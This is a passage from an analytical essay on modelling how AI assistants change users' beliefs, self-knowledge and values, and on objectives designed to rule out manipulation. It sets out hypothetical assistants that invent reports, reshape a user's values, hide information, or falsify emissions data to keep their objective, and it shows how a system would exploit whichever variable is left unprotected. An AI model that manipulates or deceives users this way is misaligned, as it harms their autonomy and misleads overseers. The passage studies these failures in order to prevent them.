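Ana's choices will be noisy. With β = 1, she almost never gets the first comparison wrong, because the gaps are large. In the second, if she has learned that she loves group running, she picks the run over the walk about 82% of the time. If she hasn't, she picks it about 8% of the time. Asking three times and taking the majority would raise the 82% to 91%.

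Two choices can mislead us if more than one thing changed, as in the earlier case where w rose to 15 and p to 0.4. The plan is then worth 13.5 and the run 1, so she takes the weekend and the walk, and we wrongly diagnose a pure belief change. Ratings do better than single choices because three ratings let us solve for the three unknowns. If she rates the plan at 13.5, then w = 13.5 / 0.9 = 15. Her rating of 1 for the run gives e = 1, and her rating of 7 for the class gives p = (7 − 1) / 15 = 0.4. All this relies on the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say we cannot do without, chiefly that Ana tends to choose what she rates highly, and that she believes us about the plan.

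We also can't tell from the two choices whether Ana had always loved running in a group, whether the conversation made her love it, or whether it only persuaded her that she does. To find out, we need to study other people. We could take two hundred people like her, have the assistant talk to half of them about school sport, and send all of them to the class. If both halves enjoy it at 5, they already liked running in a group. If only the half who had the conversation enjoy it, the conversation made them like it. If nobody enjoys it, the conversation misled the half who had it.

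### Yoghurt buyers who had already tried it

Economists have faced a similar problem with advertising. An advertisement can raise sales by telling people about a product or by giving it prestige, so a rise in sales doesn't show which effect caused it. *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising* (Ackerberg, 2001) separates the two by comparing people who have tried a brand of yoghurt with people who haven't. Those who have tried it already know what it is like, so information should mostly affect those who haven't, while prestige should affect both groups.

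He applied this to Yoplait 150, a new yoghurt. According to slides by Adamopoulos (2011) summarising the study, the data followed 2,000 American households in two areas from 1986 to 1988 and recorded their purchases, the weekly prices and the television advertisements they were exposed to. Because the brand was new, every household started without experience of it. Because yoghurt doesn't keep, a purchase shows that someone wanted it that week, not that they were stocking up.

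The table gives the estimated effect of advertising on the choice to buy, with standard errors in brackets. The second model accounts for differences in how much households like the brand.

| | Simple model | Model with differences between households |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on people who had never bought it | 2.04 (0.72) | 2.31 (0.78) |
| Effect on people who had bought it | 0.90 (0.64) | 0.43 (1.21) |
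| Difference, attributed to information | 1.14 | 1.87 |

For an average household that had never bought the yoghurt, one more 30-second commercial a week had about the same effect as a price cut of 10 cents. The commercials had less effect as people made more purchases. Ackerberg concluded that the advertisements mainly informed people. *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets* (Ackerberg, 2003) reached the same conclusion with a model in which buyers learn over time.

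The figure for experienced buyers is imprecise. Its 95% interval in the second model runs from about −1.9 to 2.8, so they may have responded as strongly as new buyers. The interpretation also assumes that prestige works equally on both groups. If an attractive image matters most to people who have no opinion of a product yet, the method wrongly classifies its effect as information. Households who saw more of the advertisements may already have liked the brand, which Ackerberg tried to correct for by using the average intensity of advertising. Yoghurt may also not be typical, since advertising for long-established groceries can keep affecting people who know the product well.

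Anand and Shachar (2011), in *Advertising, the matchmaker*, look for a different sign of information. In their study of television programmes, they note that an informative advertisement can make some people less likely to watch a programme by showing them that it doesn't suit them. An advertisement that only added appeal would not be expected to do this. If an assistant's talk of running classes leads some users to join one and puts others off, depending on what suits them, it is probably giving them information.

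To use Ackerberg's design on the assistant, we would compare newcomers with people who have taken the class every week for a year. These regulars know how well it works for them and how much they enjoy it. If the assistant's praise of athletic people makes newcomers keener on the class but doesn't affect the regulars, the newcomers probably learned something or think they did. If it makes the regulars keener too, it has probably changed how much they care about fitness, at least for the moment. The design doesn't separate belief change from self-knowledge, because a year of classes teaches people about both the class and their own tastes. Likewise, a first pot of yoghurt might teach someone that the brand is creamy or that she likes creamy yoghurt.

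### What the 2026 studies of AI influence measure

Experiments on how AI systems influence people have become large, and most ask participants to move a slider before and after a conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. For some participants it had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as making them depend on it) or helpful, and for some it used a profile of their personality and background. Before and after 5 to 10 exchanges, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100.

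The ratings moved by about 16 points on average, up or down, although the median change was near zero. The free-choice experiments showed that some of that movement would occur if people rated the same statement twice. Shen and colleagues found that existing tools for spotting manipulative language barely predicted how far a person's rating moved; the best had a correlation of 0.14. Language models asked to predict the movement directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46.

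Shen and colleagues call the movement a belief shift, which fits statements like "Paid mental health tools are generally more effective than free practices" because they are claims about the world. But "Overworking can improve life outcomes" depends on what someone counts as an improvement. A participant who came out of the conversation caring more about money and less about free time could rate it higher without changing any prediction about the effects of overworking. The study didn't measure what people did afterwards or whether the shifts lasted, so it also can't distinguish a lasting change from a passing mood.

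*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave a view on a public policy, divided a sum between two investment funds or chose between two food supplements. They then talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards that favoured the same side. The experimenters told one version of the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear. They gave another version the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy experiments, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's messages and 8.8% of the second's.

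On policy and investment, both versions shifted people's positions more than the cards did. On supplements the results were mixed, and the version told not to deceive was less effective than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would act, by letting them sign a petition, donate part of their bonus, stake money on their investment plan or pay for a trial of the supplement. Some of the changes therefore extended beyond people's slider responses, but either a new belief or a new value could have led them to act.

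Akbulut and colleagues define belief change as "changes in internal belief or preference", so by design their measure doesn't distinguish the two. Their investment experiment nearly does, because it asked participants to divide the money so as to maximise profit over five years. As with the tennis players, the goal is given, so someone who moves money into the riskier fund has probably changed their mind about which fund will earn more. But some participants may have ignored the instruction and followed their own taste for risk.

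| What participants gave | Belief change could move it | Self-knowledge could move it | Value change could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that paid mental health tools work better (Shen and colleagues) | Yes | Hardly | Hardly |
| Agreement that overworking can improve life outcomes (Shen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Division of money to maximise profit (Akbulut and colleagues) | Yes | Hardly | Only if they ignored the goal |
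| Preference between two supplements (Akbulut and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support for a policy, or a donation to promote it (Akbulut and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Such experiments would be far more informative if they asked participants a few more questions. In one of the supplement tasks, one product brings on sleep quickly but may leave people groggy in the morning, and the other is slower and gentler. Suppose a participant values the quick sleep at 6 and a groggy morning at −10, and puts the chance that the quick product will make her groggy at 0.8. The quick product is then worth 6 − 0.8 × 10 = −2 to her compared with the gentle one, so she picks the gentle one. After the conversation she rates the quick one at +2. She may now put the risk at 0.4, or mind grogginess only half as much, or have realised that quick sleep is worth 10 to her.

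The experimenters could have detected a change in belief directly by asking her, before and after, how likely grogginess was. They could also have asked which product she would take if that chance were known to be 0.8, since she would still choose the gentle one if only her belief had changed, and the quick one otherwise. To tell the other two explanations apart, they could ask what she would give up for a quick product with no side effects, which is worth 6 to her if she has merely stopped minding grogginess and 10 if she has found out how much she wants to sleep. To tell whether she found that out or the model talked her into it, they would again need a comparison with people who tried the product without the conversation.

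## How the choice of model decides which influence is manipulation

Even if we had asked Ana enough questions to know exactly which variable a conversation had changed, we would still need a rule for deciding whether the assistant had manipulated her. The rules a designer can write depend on the variables in the model.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

To say that an AI system influenced someone, we have to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person may still change, because people change without AI. A policy π influences the person if it gives their reward parameter a different course from the one it would have taken:

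P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

A conversation that moves Ana's rating of the class from 3 to 7 is influence if she would otherwise have kept rating it 3. Bringing a change forward is also influence. If a friend would have shown her a good trial next month, telling her about it today changes the sequence of her ratings. An assistant that hides the trial also influences her, although her rating never changes.

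An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. In the earlier two-evening example, every optimal policy under the real-time objective talks to Ana during the first film and then books the class. Under the initial-reward objective, two films are best with or without the conversation. There is no incentive for influence because one optimal policy leaves Ana alone, but another persuades her and then books the second film anyway. Influence can therefore still happen under an objective that creates no incentive for it.

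The definition covers both good and bad influence, and it also applies to part of a person. If we replace θ with v, b or q, we can say that a policy influences what Ana believes but not what she values.

### Five ways from 3 to 7

The assistant might do any of five things, each of which raises Ana's rating of the class from 3 to 7 and leaves her rating of the film at 5.

- It shows her a true report. The class really does improve fitness with probability 0.6, and p rises from 0.2 to 0.6.
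- It invents a report. The true probability is 0.2, and p rises to 0.6.
- It books one trial class. She would always have got 5 points of enjoyment from group running, and now she knows it.
- It shows her pictures of athletic people every day until w has risen from 10 to 30.
- It prompts her when she is tired. This Ana knows that she loves group running and rates the class at 7 when rested. When tired she expects only 1 point of enjoyment, so she rates it at 3. The prompt gets her moving, the tiredness lifts, and she gets her usual 5 points.

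The table gives the value of the class when we use the true probability and the enjoyment she would really get.

| What the assistant does | What changes | Value of the class | Gain or loss from giving up the film (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a true report | World beliefs | 7 | +2 |
| Invents a report | World beliefs | 3 | −2 |
| Books a trial class | Self-beliefs | 7 | +2 |
| Shows athletic people daily | Values | 3 by her old values, 7 by her new ones | −2 or +2 |
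| Prompts her when tired | A passing state | 7 | +2 |

A DR-MDP has the same numbers in all five rows, and every case counts as normatively ambiguous influence. An assistant that optimizes the initial-reward objective books the film every time, so Ana loses 2 points a week after the true report, the trial class and the prompt. An assistant that optimizes the real-time objective books the class every time and records a gain of 2 points a week, even after the lie, when she is losing 2. Over the 50 weeks after a lie, it would record a gain of 100 when she had lost 100. It would also have no reason to look for a true report if inventing one was quicker.

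Once the model separates the variables, we can ask whether one policy is best under all the values Ana could have, given correct beliefs about the world and herself. Such a policy exists in four rows. Only the case where her values change remains ambiguous.

The fifth row assumes that tiredness distorts her forecast. If the forecast was accurate, the prompt costs her 2 points.

Scoring by correct beliefs and Ana's starting values also doesn't stop the assistant from changing those values. Suppose that she makes her own bookings, that the true probability is 0.6, and that she distrusts reports, so p stays at 0.2. If the assistant raises her w to 30, she rates the class at 7 and goes. By her starting values and the true probability, the class scores 10 × 0.6 + 1 = 7, 2 more than the film. The objective judges the class by her old values, but it still rewards the assistant for changing them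 when that is the easiest way to get her to go. A designer who wants to protect w needs a separate rule about w.

### Bob and Diana, factored

Carroll and colleagues used the same numbers to model Bob, who would be changed by conspiracy content, and Diana, who would be energised by a trainer's nudge. They concluded that the mathematical structure may not determine which self to follow. They do not break the two cases down into components, but we can.

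Let H be the hypothesis that the content is true, for Bob, or that exercise will make her feel better, for Diana. Let the action, which is the content or the nudge, be worth 100 if H is true and −100 if it is false. Let doing nothing be worth −100 if H is true and 10 if it is false. Natural Bob and tired Diana are both sure that H is false, so they rate the action at −100 and doing nothing at 10. Influenced Bob and energised Diana are both sure that H is true, so they rate the action at 100 and doing nothing at −100. These are the same ratings as in the DR-MDP, but v never changes for either person.

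Now suppose that the content is false and that exercise does help Diana. The table scores ten steps by correct beliefs.

| | Always act | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | −1,000 | 100 |
| Diana | 1,000 | −1,000 |

A single objective now results in leaving Bob alone and nudging Diana, without anyone having to decide whether the earlier or the later self has more authority.

This result depends on filling in the story this way. Diana may know how she will feel after exercising and simply care more about rest when she is tired. Her case is then a conflict of values and stays ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility, warning that the nudge may be paternalistic if she has good reason not to want to be bothered. Bob may likewise have come to value the company of other conspiracy theorists, whatever he thinks of their theories. We could get some evidence about Diana by waiting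 until she has done several workouts and is tired again, asking how she expects to feel after exercising, and comparing her answer with how she then feels. To check Bob's beliefs, we would have to check whether the content is accurate.

### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective of their own, called ParetoUD, that avoids choosing between selves. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

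EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of the policy when R_θ scores every step. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by all the rest. This doesn't require comparing one self's rewards with another's.

Their example is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may encourage either career.

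The criterion does less well on Ana's case. Suppose inaction means a film every week. In all five rows of the earlier table, her starting θ rates the class at 3 and vetoes any policy that leads her to it, so the criterion blocks the true report along with the lie. If we instead give a veto to each set of values and score with correct beliefs, the class passes at 7 after the true report, the trial class and the prompt. It fails at 3 after the lie, and it fails after the daily pictures because her old values still rate it at 3. The result for Diana also changes. ParetoUD leaves her on the couch because tired Diana vetoes the nudge, whereas the factored version nudges her if exercise does help.

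Kanwal and Tran object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, since inaction always passes a comparison with itself. Factoring weakens this objection by removing vetoes that rest on mistakes, but ParetoUD can still allow a change in values that nobody asked for. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, and the assistant both triples Ana's w and books the class. The class is worth 7 by her old values and 19 by her new ones, so the policy passes under both. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the cause, which is that their reward functions score what the system does and cannot directly score a move from one reward function to another.

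### Levers and their proper settings

Philosophers divided the person into parts before AI researchers did. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes a manipulator as someone who adjusts another person's psychological levers of belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter for the decision at hand. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what is important. For Noggle, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever further from its ideal.

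On this account, true information can be manipulative. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning lay-offs, so that she will be too anxious to resist him. What he says is true, and she already knows it. Noggle also retells the story that B. F. Skinner's students paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, and that he ended up lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true, the students gave him a desire without changing any belief about where it was best to stand.

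On Noggle's account, the true report and the trial class are not manipulation, and the lie is. The prompt is acceptable if it reminds a tired Ana of something she knows when rested, but the same prompt could tempt her into a purchase that she would regret. The daily pictures are again the hard case. If Ana comes to crave fitness while still thinking that it deserves its old weight, her desire no longer matches her judgement, and the assistant has manipulated her. If the pictures changed her judgement as well, the two match, and we have to ask what the ideal setting is for a judgement about how much fitness matters. Noggle grants that reasonable people often disagree about smaller questions of this kind, such as whether an occasion calls for anger or mere annoyance.

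His account also depends on what the influencer is trying to do. An assistant that sincerely but wrongly tells Ana that p is 0.6 has not manipulated her, although she loses the same 2 points a week as she would after a lie.

Recent work on AI mostly defines manipulation by how it operates. Akbulut and colleagues define it as deliberately bypassing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, with deception as a special case. Shen and colleagues contrast open persuasion with the covert pursuit of an aim the user has not agreed to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence.

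These definitions classify some cases differently from any score based on Ana's final state. An invented anecdote that happens to correct her p brings her 2 points a week, but it is still deception. Suppose instead that the assistant shows her an accurate and complete report because the gym secretly pays the assistant's maker a commission. Her beliefs have moved towards their ideal by Noggle's test, but the hidden aim counts against the assistant under the contrast that Shen and colleagues draw. A model with v, b and q records where Ana ended up, so a designer who wants either verdict must also record what the assistant did and what it was pursuing.

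### Protecting part of the person

Instead of judging each change, a designer can try to remove the system's reason for causing any. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, split the state into a robust part, s, and a "delicate" part, z. A delicate part is one for which it is hard to write a reward and which deliberate action can easily damage. They give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. They train the system on the return it would have earned if its action had affected everything except z:

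score(a) = return from a, with z as it would have been under a default action

If the action changes z, the score ignores the change, so the system has nothing to gain from controlling z.

The assistant's gain from each act then depends on which parts of Ana the designer calls delicate. The table gives the credited value of the class. The starting values are w = 10, p = 0.2 and e = 1. Protected variables keep these values, and the others take their new ones.

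| Treatment of the variables | True report | Lie | Trial class | Daily pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing protected | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| w protected | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| w and p protected | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| w, p and e protected | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| w protected, p set to the true probability | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Protecting p removes the reward for both lying and informing, because both acts move p in the same direction. Only the last row distinguishes them, by comparing p with the facts.

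The method removes the incentive to change z, but the system may still change it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need z to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but delicate state to a puzzle box, which opens easily to the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling. Carroll and colleagues reply that many real settings do not look stable, including Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender system. Carroll and colleagues therefore include side effects in their definition of an incentive. If an objective rewards only random behaviour, and that behaviour happens to change people, they count the objective as creating an incentive for influence, although the system gains nothing from the change.

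To compute the score, the designer must also estimate what an action would lead to if it did not affect z. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot measure this beyond a single time step, so the designer needs a causal model of how Ana changes.

A related problem, belief tampering, arises when a system learns its objective from people whose beliefs it can alter. In an example from an alignment forum, an AI runs a company for shareholders who want profit but would accept less if they learned the company was contributing to global warming. If the AI aims to preserve its current objective, it has a reason to give them false emissions figures. An assistant whose objective is to book films could likewise gain by hiding the good trial from Ana. Her θ would stay at 3, so a designer who checked only for changes in her ratings would see nothing wrong. A comparison with inaction would reveal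 the influence if she would otherwise have found the trial herself.

One proposed remedy is to use people's feedback only to train a new agent, so that no agent collects reward from judgements it has altered. This suits systems that learn in large, separate rounds, but not an assistant that adjusts to Ana every day.

### Different limits for values and beliefs

Kanwal and Tran treat these questions as constraints on what a system may do while it pursues someone's well-being. For preferences, they compare the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

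Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here d measures the distance between two average preference states. The system must keep Δ(t) below a limit at every step, and the sum of Δ(t) over all steps below a budget. The expected error of factual beliefs that shape preferences must not grow from one step to the next.

If we apply the first rule to w with a limit of 5, the daily pictures break it because they move w by 20. As written, the rule limits the total distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. A slow rise to 30 would therefore break it just as a sudden one would. A change also uses more of the budget the longer it lasts, so a rise of 5 that lasts ten weeks uses 50.

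The belief rule allows the true report, which cuts the error in p from 0.4 to 0, and forbids the lie, which raises the error from 0 to 0.4. It also forbids the misleading selection of true stories from the running class, because that raises the error even though every statement is true. It allows the assistant to say nothing while Ana goes on underestimating the class.

The limit on preferences misses some changes because it compares averages. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to raise Ana's w from 10 to 20 or to lower it to 0. The average is still 10, so Δ is 0, even though her values change a lot either way. Carroll and colleagues' definition would capture this influence because it compares whole distributions.

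Kanwal and Tran's model has no variable for self-beliefs, so what Ana learns from the trial class counts against the same budget as the pictures.

Their baseline can be something other than inaction. For a teaching system, they suggest a human tutor, which would allow far more change. They also require that the person not reject what happened when looking back at the end. That rule would still allow the pictures, since an Ana with w = 30 is glad that she goes to the class, so only the limit on preference shifts protects her old values.

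### Whether advertising changes tastes

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether advertising harms people, and part of the disagreement is over what it changes. Dixit and Norman, in *Advertising And Welfare*, assume that it changes tastes. They find that markets produce too much advertising, whether we judge by people's tastes before they see it or after.

The choice of tastes does not always matter. Suppose a campaign costs a gym £80 and lets it raise the price of a class from £10 to £12, and the same 50 people keep coming. The gym gains £100 in fees and is £20 ahead. But the members pay that £100, so the gym and its members together are £80 worse off. Since the members attend the same classes as before, this is true whether we judge both situations by their old tastes or both by their new ones.

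Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, deny that advertising changes tastes. They treat an advertisement as a second good that goes with the first, as butter goes with bread, and keep the person's deeper preferences over both goods fixed. In their model, Ana values the class at 3 alone and at 7 with the pictures. She always had both valuations, so her preferences are not ambiguous, and the pictures have made her better off.

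But *becker and murphy on advertising* (Quiggin, 2006) points out that an advertisement can also complement a product by making the alternatives worse. Suppose the pictures leave the class at 3 and make Ana so discontented with sitting still that a film drops from 5 to 1. She switches to the class just as before, but her best evening is now worth 3 instead of 5. Quiggin applies a test from the model: people will pay for an advertisement that is a good, and have to be paid or forced to watch one that is a bad. Ana would give up as many as 2 points to see the pictures that improve the class, and as many as 2 to avoid the pictures that spoil the film. Since broadcasters mostly have to offer programmes to get people to watch advertisements, Quiggin concludes that most advertising is a bad.

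The test assumes that Ana can foresee the effect on her, which someone about to talk to a persuasive assistant may be unable to do. It does show that an economist can assume fixed tastes without approving of whatever people end up choosing. But Becker and Murphy's approach puts the pictures' effect in the situation, x, rather than in v, so a rule that protected only v would allow either set of pictures.

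### Training people to fit the model

AI developers sometimes deliberately influence people to make them easier to learn from. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to compare pairs of short drives in a simple delivery game. A drive lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Two drives can be compared by the total points each collected or by how far each fell short of the best possible driving. These methods rank the drives differently when one clip shows a vehicle gathering coins and the other shows it heading efficiently for the goal.

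The experimenters taught groups of ten people one method or the other, and both groups' answers then fitted their method better than an untrained group's answers did (p < 0.01). The learned reward functions were also better after training in the second method, but comparatively poor after training in the first. When the volunteers moved to a different game, only the simpler method, adding up points, carried over. The experimenters suspect that the other method had tired people out.

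Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people used their reward function to express preferences, not the function itself. If θ is whatever a learning method returns, as Carroll and colleagues define it, then training that changes people's answers can change their θ. On a factored view, v stayed the same and the rule that turns values into answers changed.

In this experiment their claim is easy to accept, because they had taught everyone the point values. The line is harder to draw with real raters, who bring their own values. Ana may give a different answer when asked which evening contained more pleasure than when asked which was the better decision, even if her values stay the same. If she answers the question about pleasure every day for a year, she may also come to care more about pleasure.

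### The variable left free

A system that gains by getting Ana to the class will tend to use whichever variable its objective leaves unprotected. If the designer protects only w, the system can gain by lying to her. If the designer protects w and p, it can change what she expects to enjoy, perhaps by giving her the kind of false memory that the choice-blindness experiments suggest she might accept. If w, p and e are all protected, it can send its prompts at the hour when she is least likely to think them over, or fill her diary until the class is the only option left.

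Noggle distinguishes cases like the full diary from manipulation because they change a person's circumstances without changing the person. He compares this to the difference between herding cattle and riding a horse. Ana ends up in the class either way, and a rule about her mental states would not prevent that.

A company can also exploit the labels. If its rules allow discoveries and lessons but not new cravings, it gains by recording a new craving as a discovery or a lesson.

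One reply is that keeping a single θ does not close these routes. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that forbids any departure from the natural course of θ. It would rule out all five acts in Ana's case, with a loss of 2 points a week in three of them. In most of their examples, it allows only inaction. It would also allow the diary trick, as long as her ratings stayed the same.

A more promising reply is to test every variable separately. The assistant may change Ana's beliefs about the class only towards the facts, and her beliefs about herself only towards what she later experiences. It may act on a passing state only in ways she accepts once the state has passed, and it may change her values only within a limit. To exploit p, the assistant must then get a falsehood past whoever checks the facts. The tests for self-beliefs and values are weaker, because much of the evidence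 comes from Ana, whom the assistant might already have changed.

For changes that nobody can classify, a designer could assume the worst and treat them as changes of value. Ana loses 2 points a week by her old values with either kind of error, but wrongly withholding the class is easier to correct. If the assistant does this for ten weeks, she has lost 20 points, and someone can still check later and show her that she would enjoy the class. If it wrongly lets her w rise to 30, she has also lost 20 points by her old values, but when someone checks, she will say that she is happy with the class and does not want to change back.

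Such a default also protects values that people would rather lose. Kanwal and Tran give addiction as a case where comparison with no intervention is not enough. A smoker might ask her assistant to help her stop wanting cigarettes, which is a change in v that a strict limit would rule out. To allow it, the model must let her values include a view about which values to have, which the reward functions in a DR-MDP cannot directly express.
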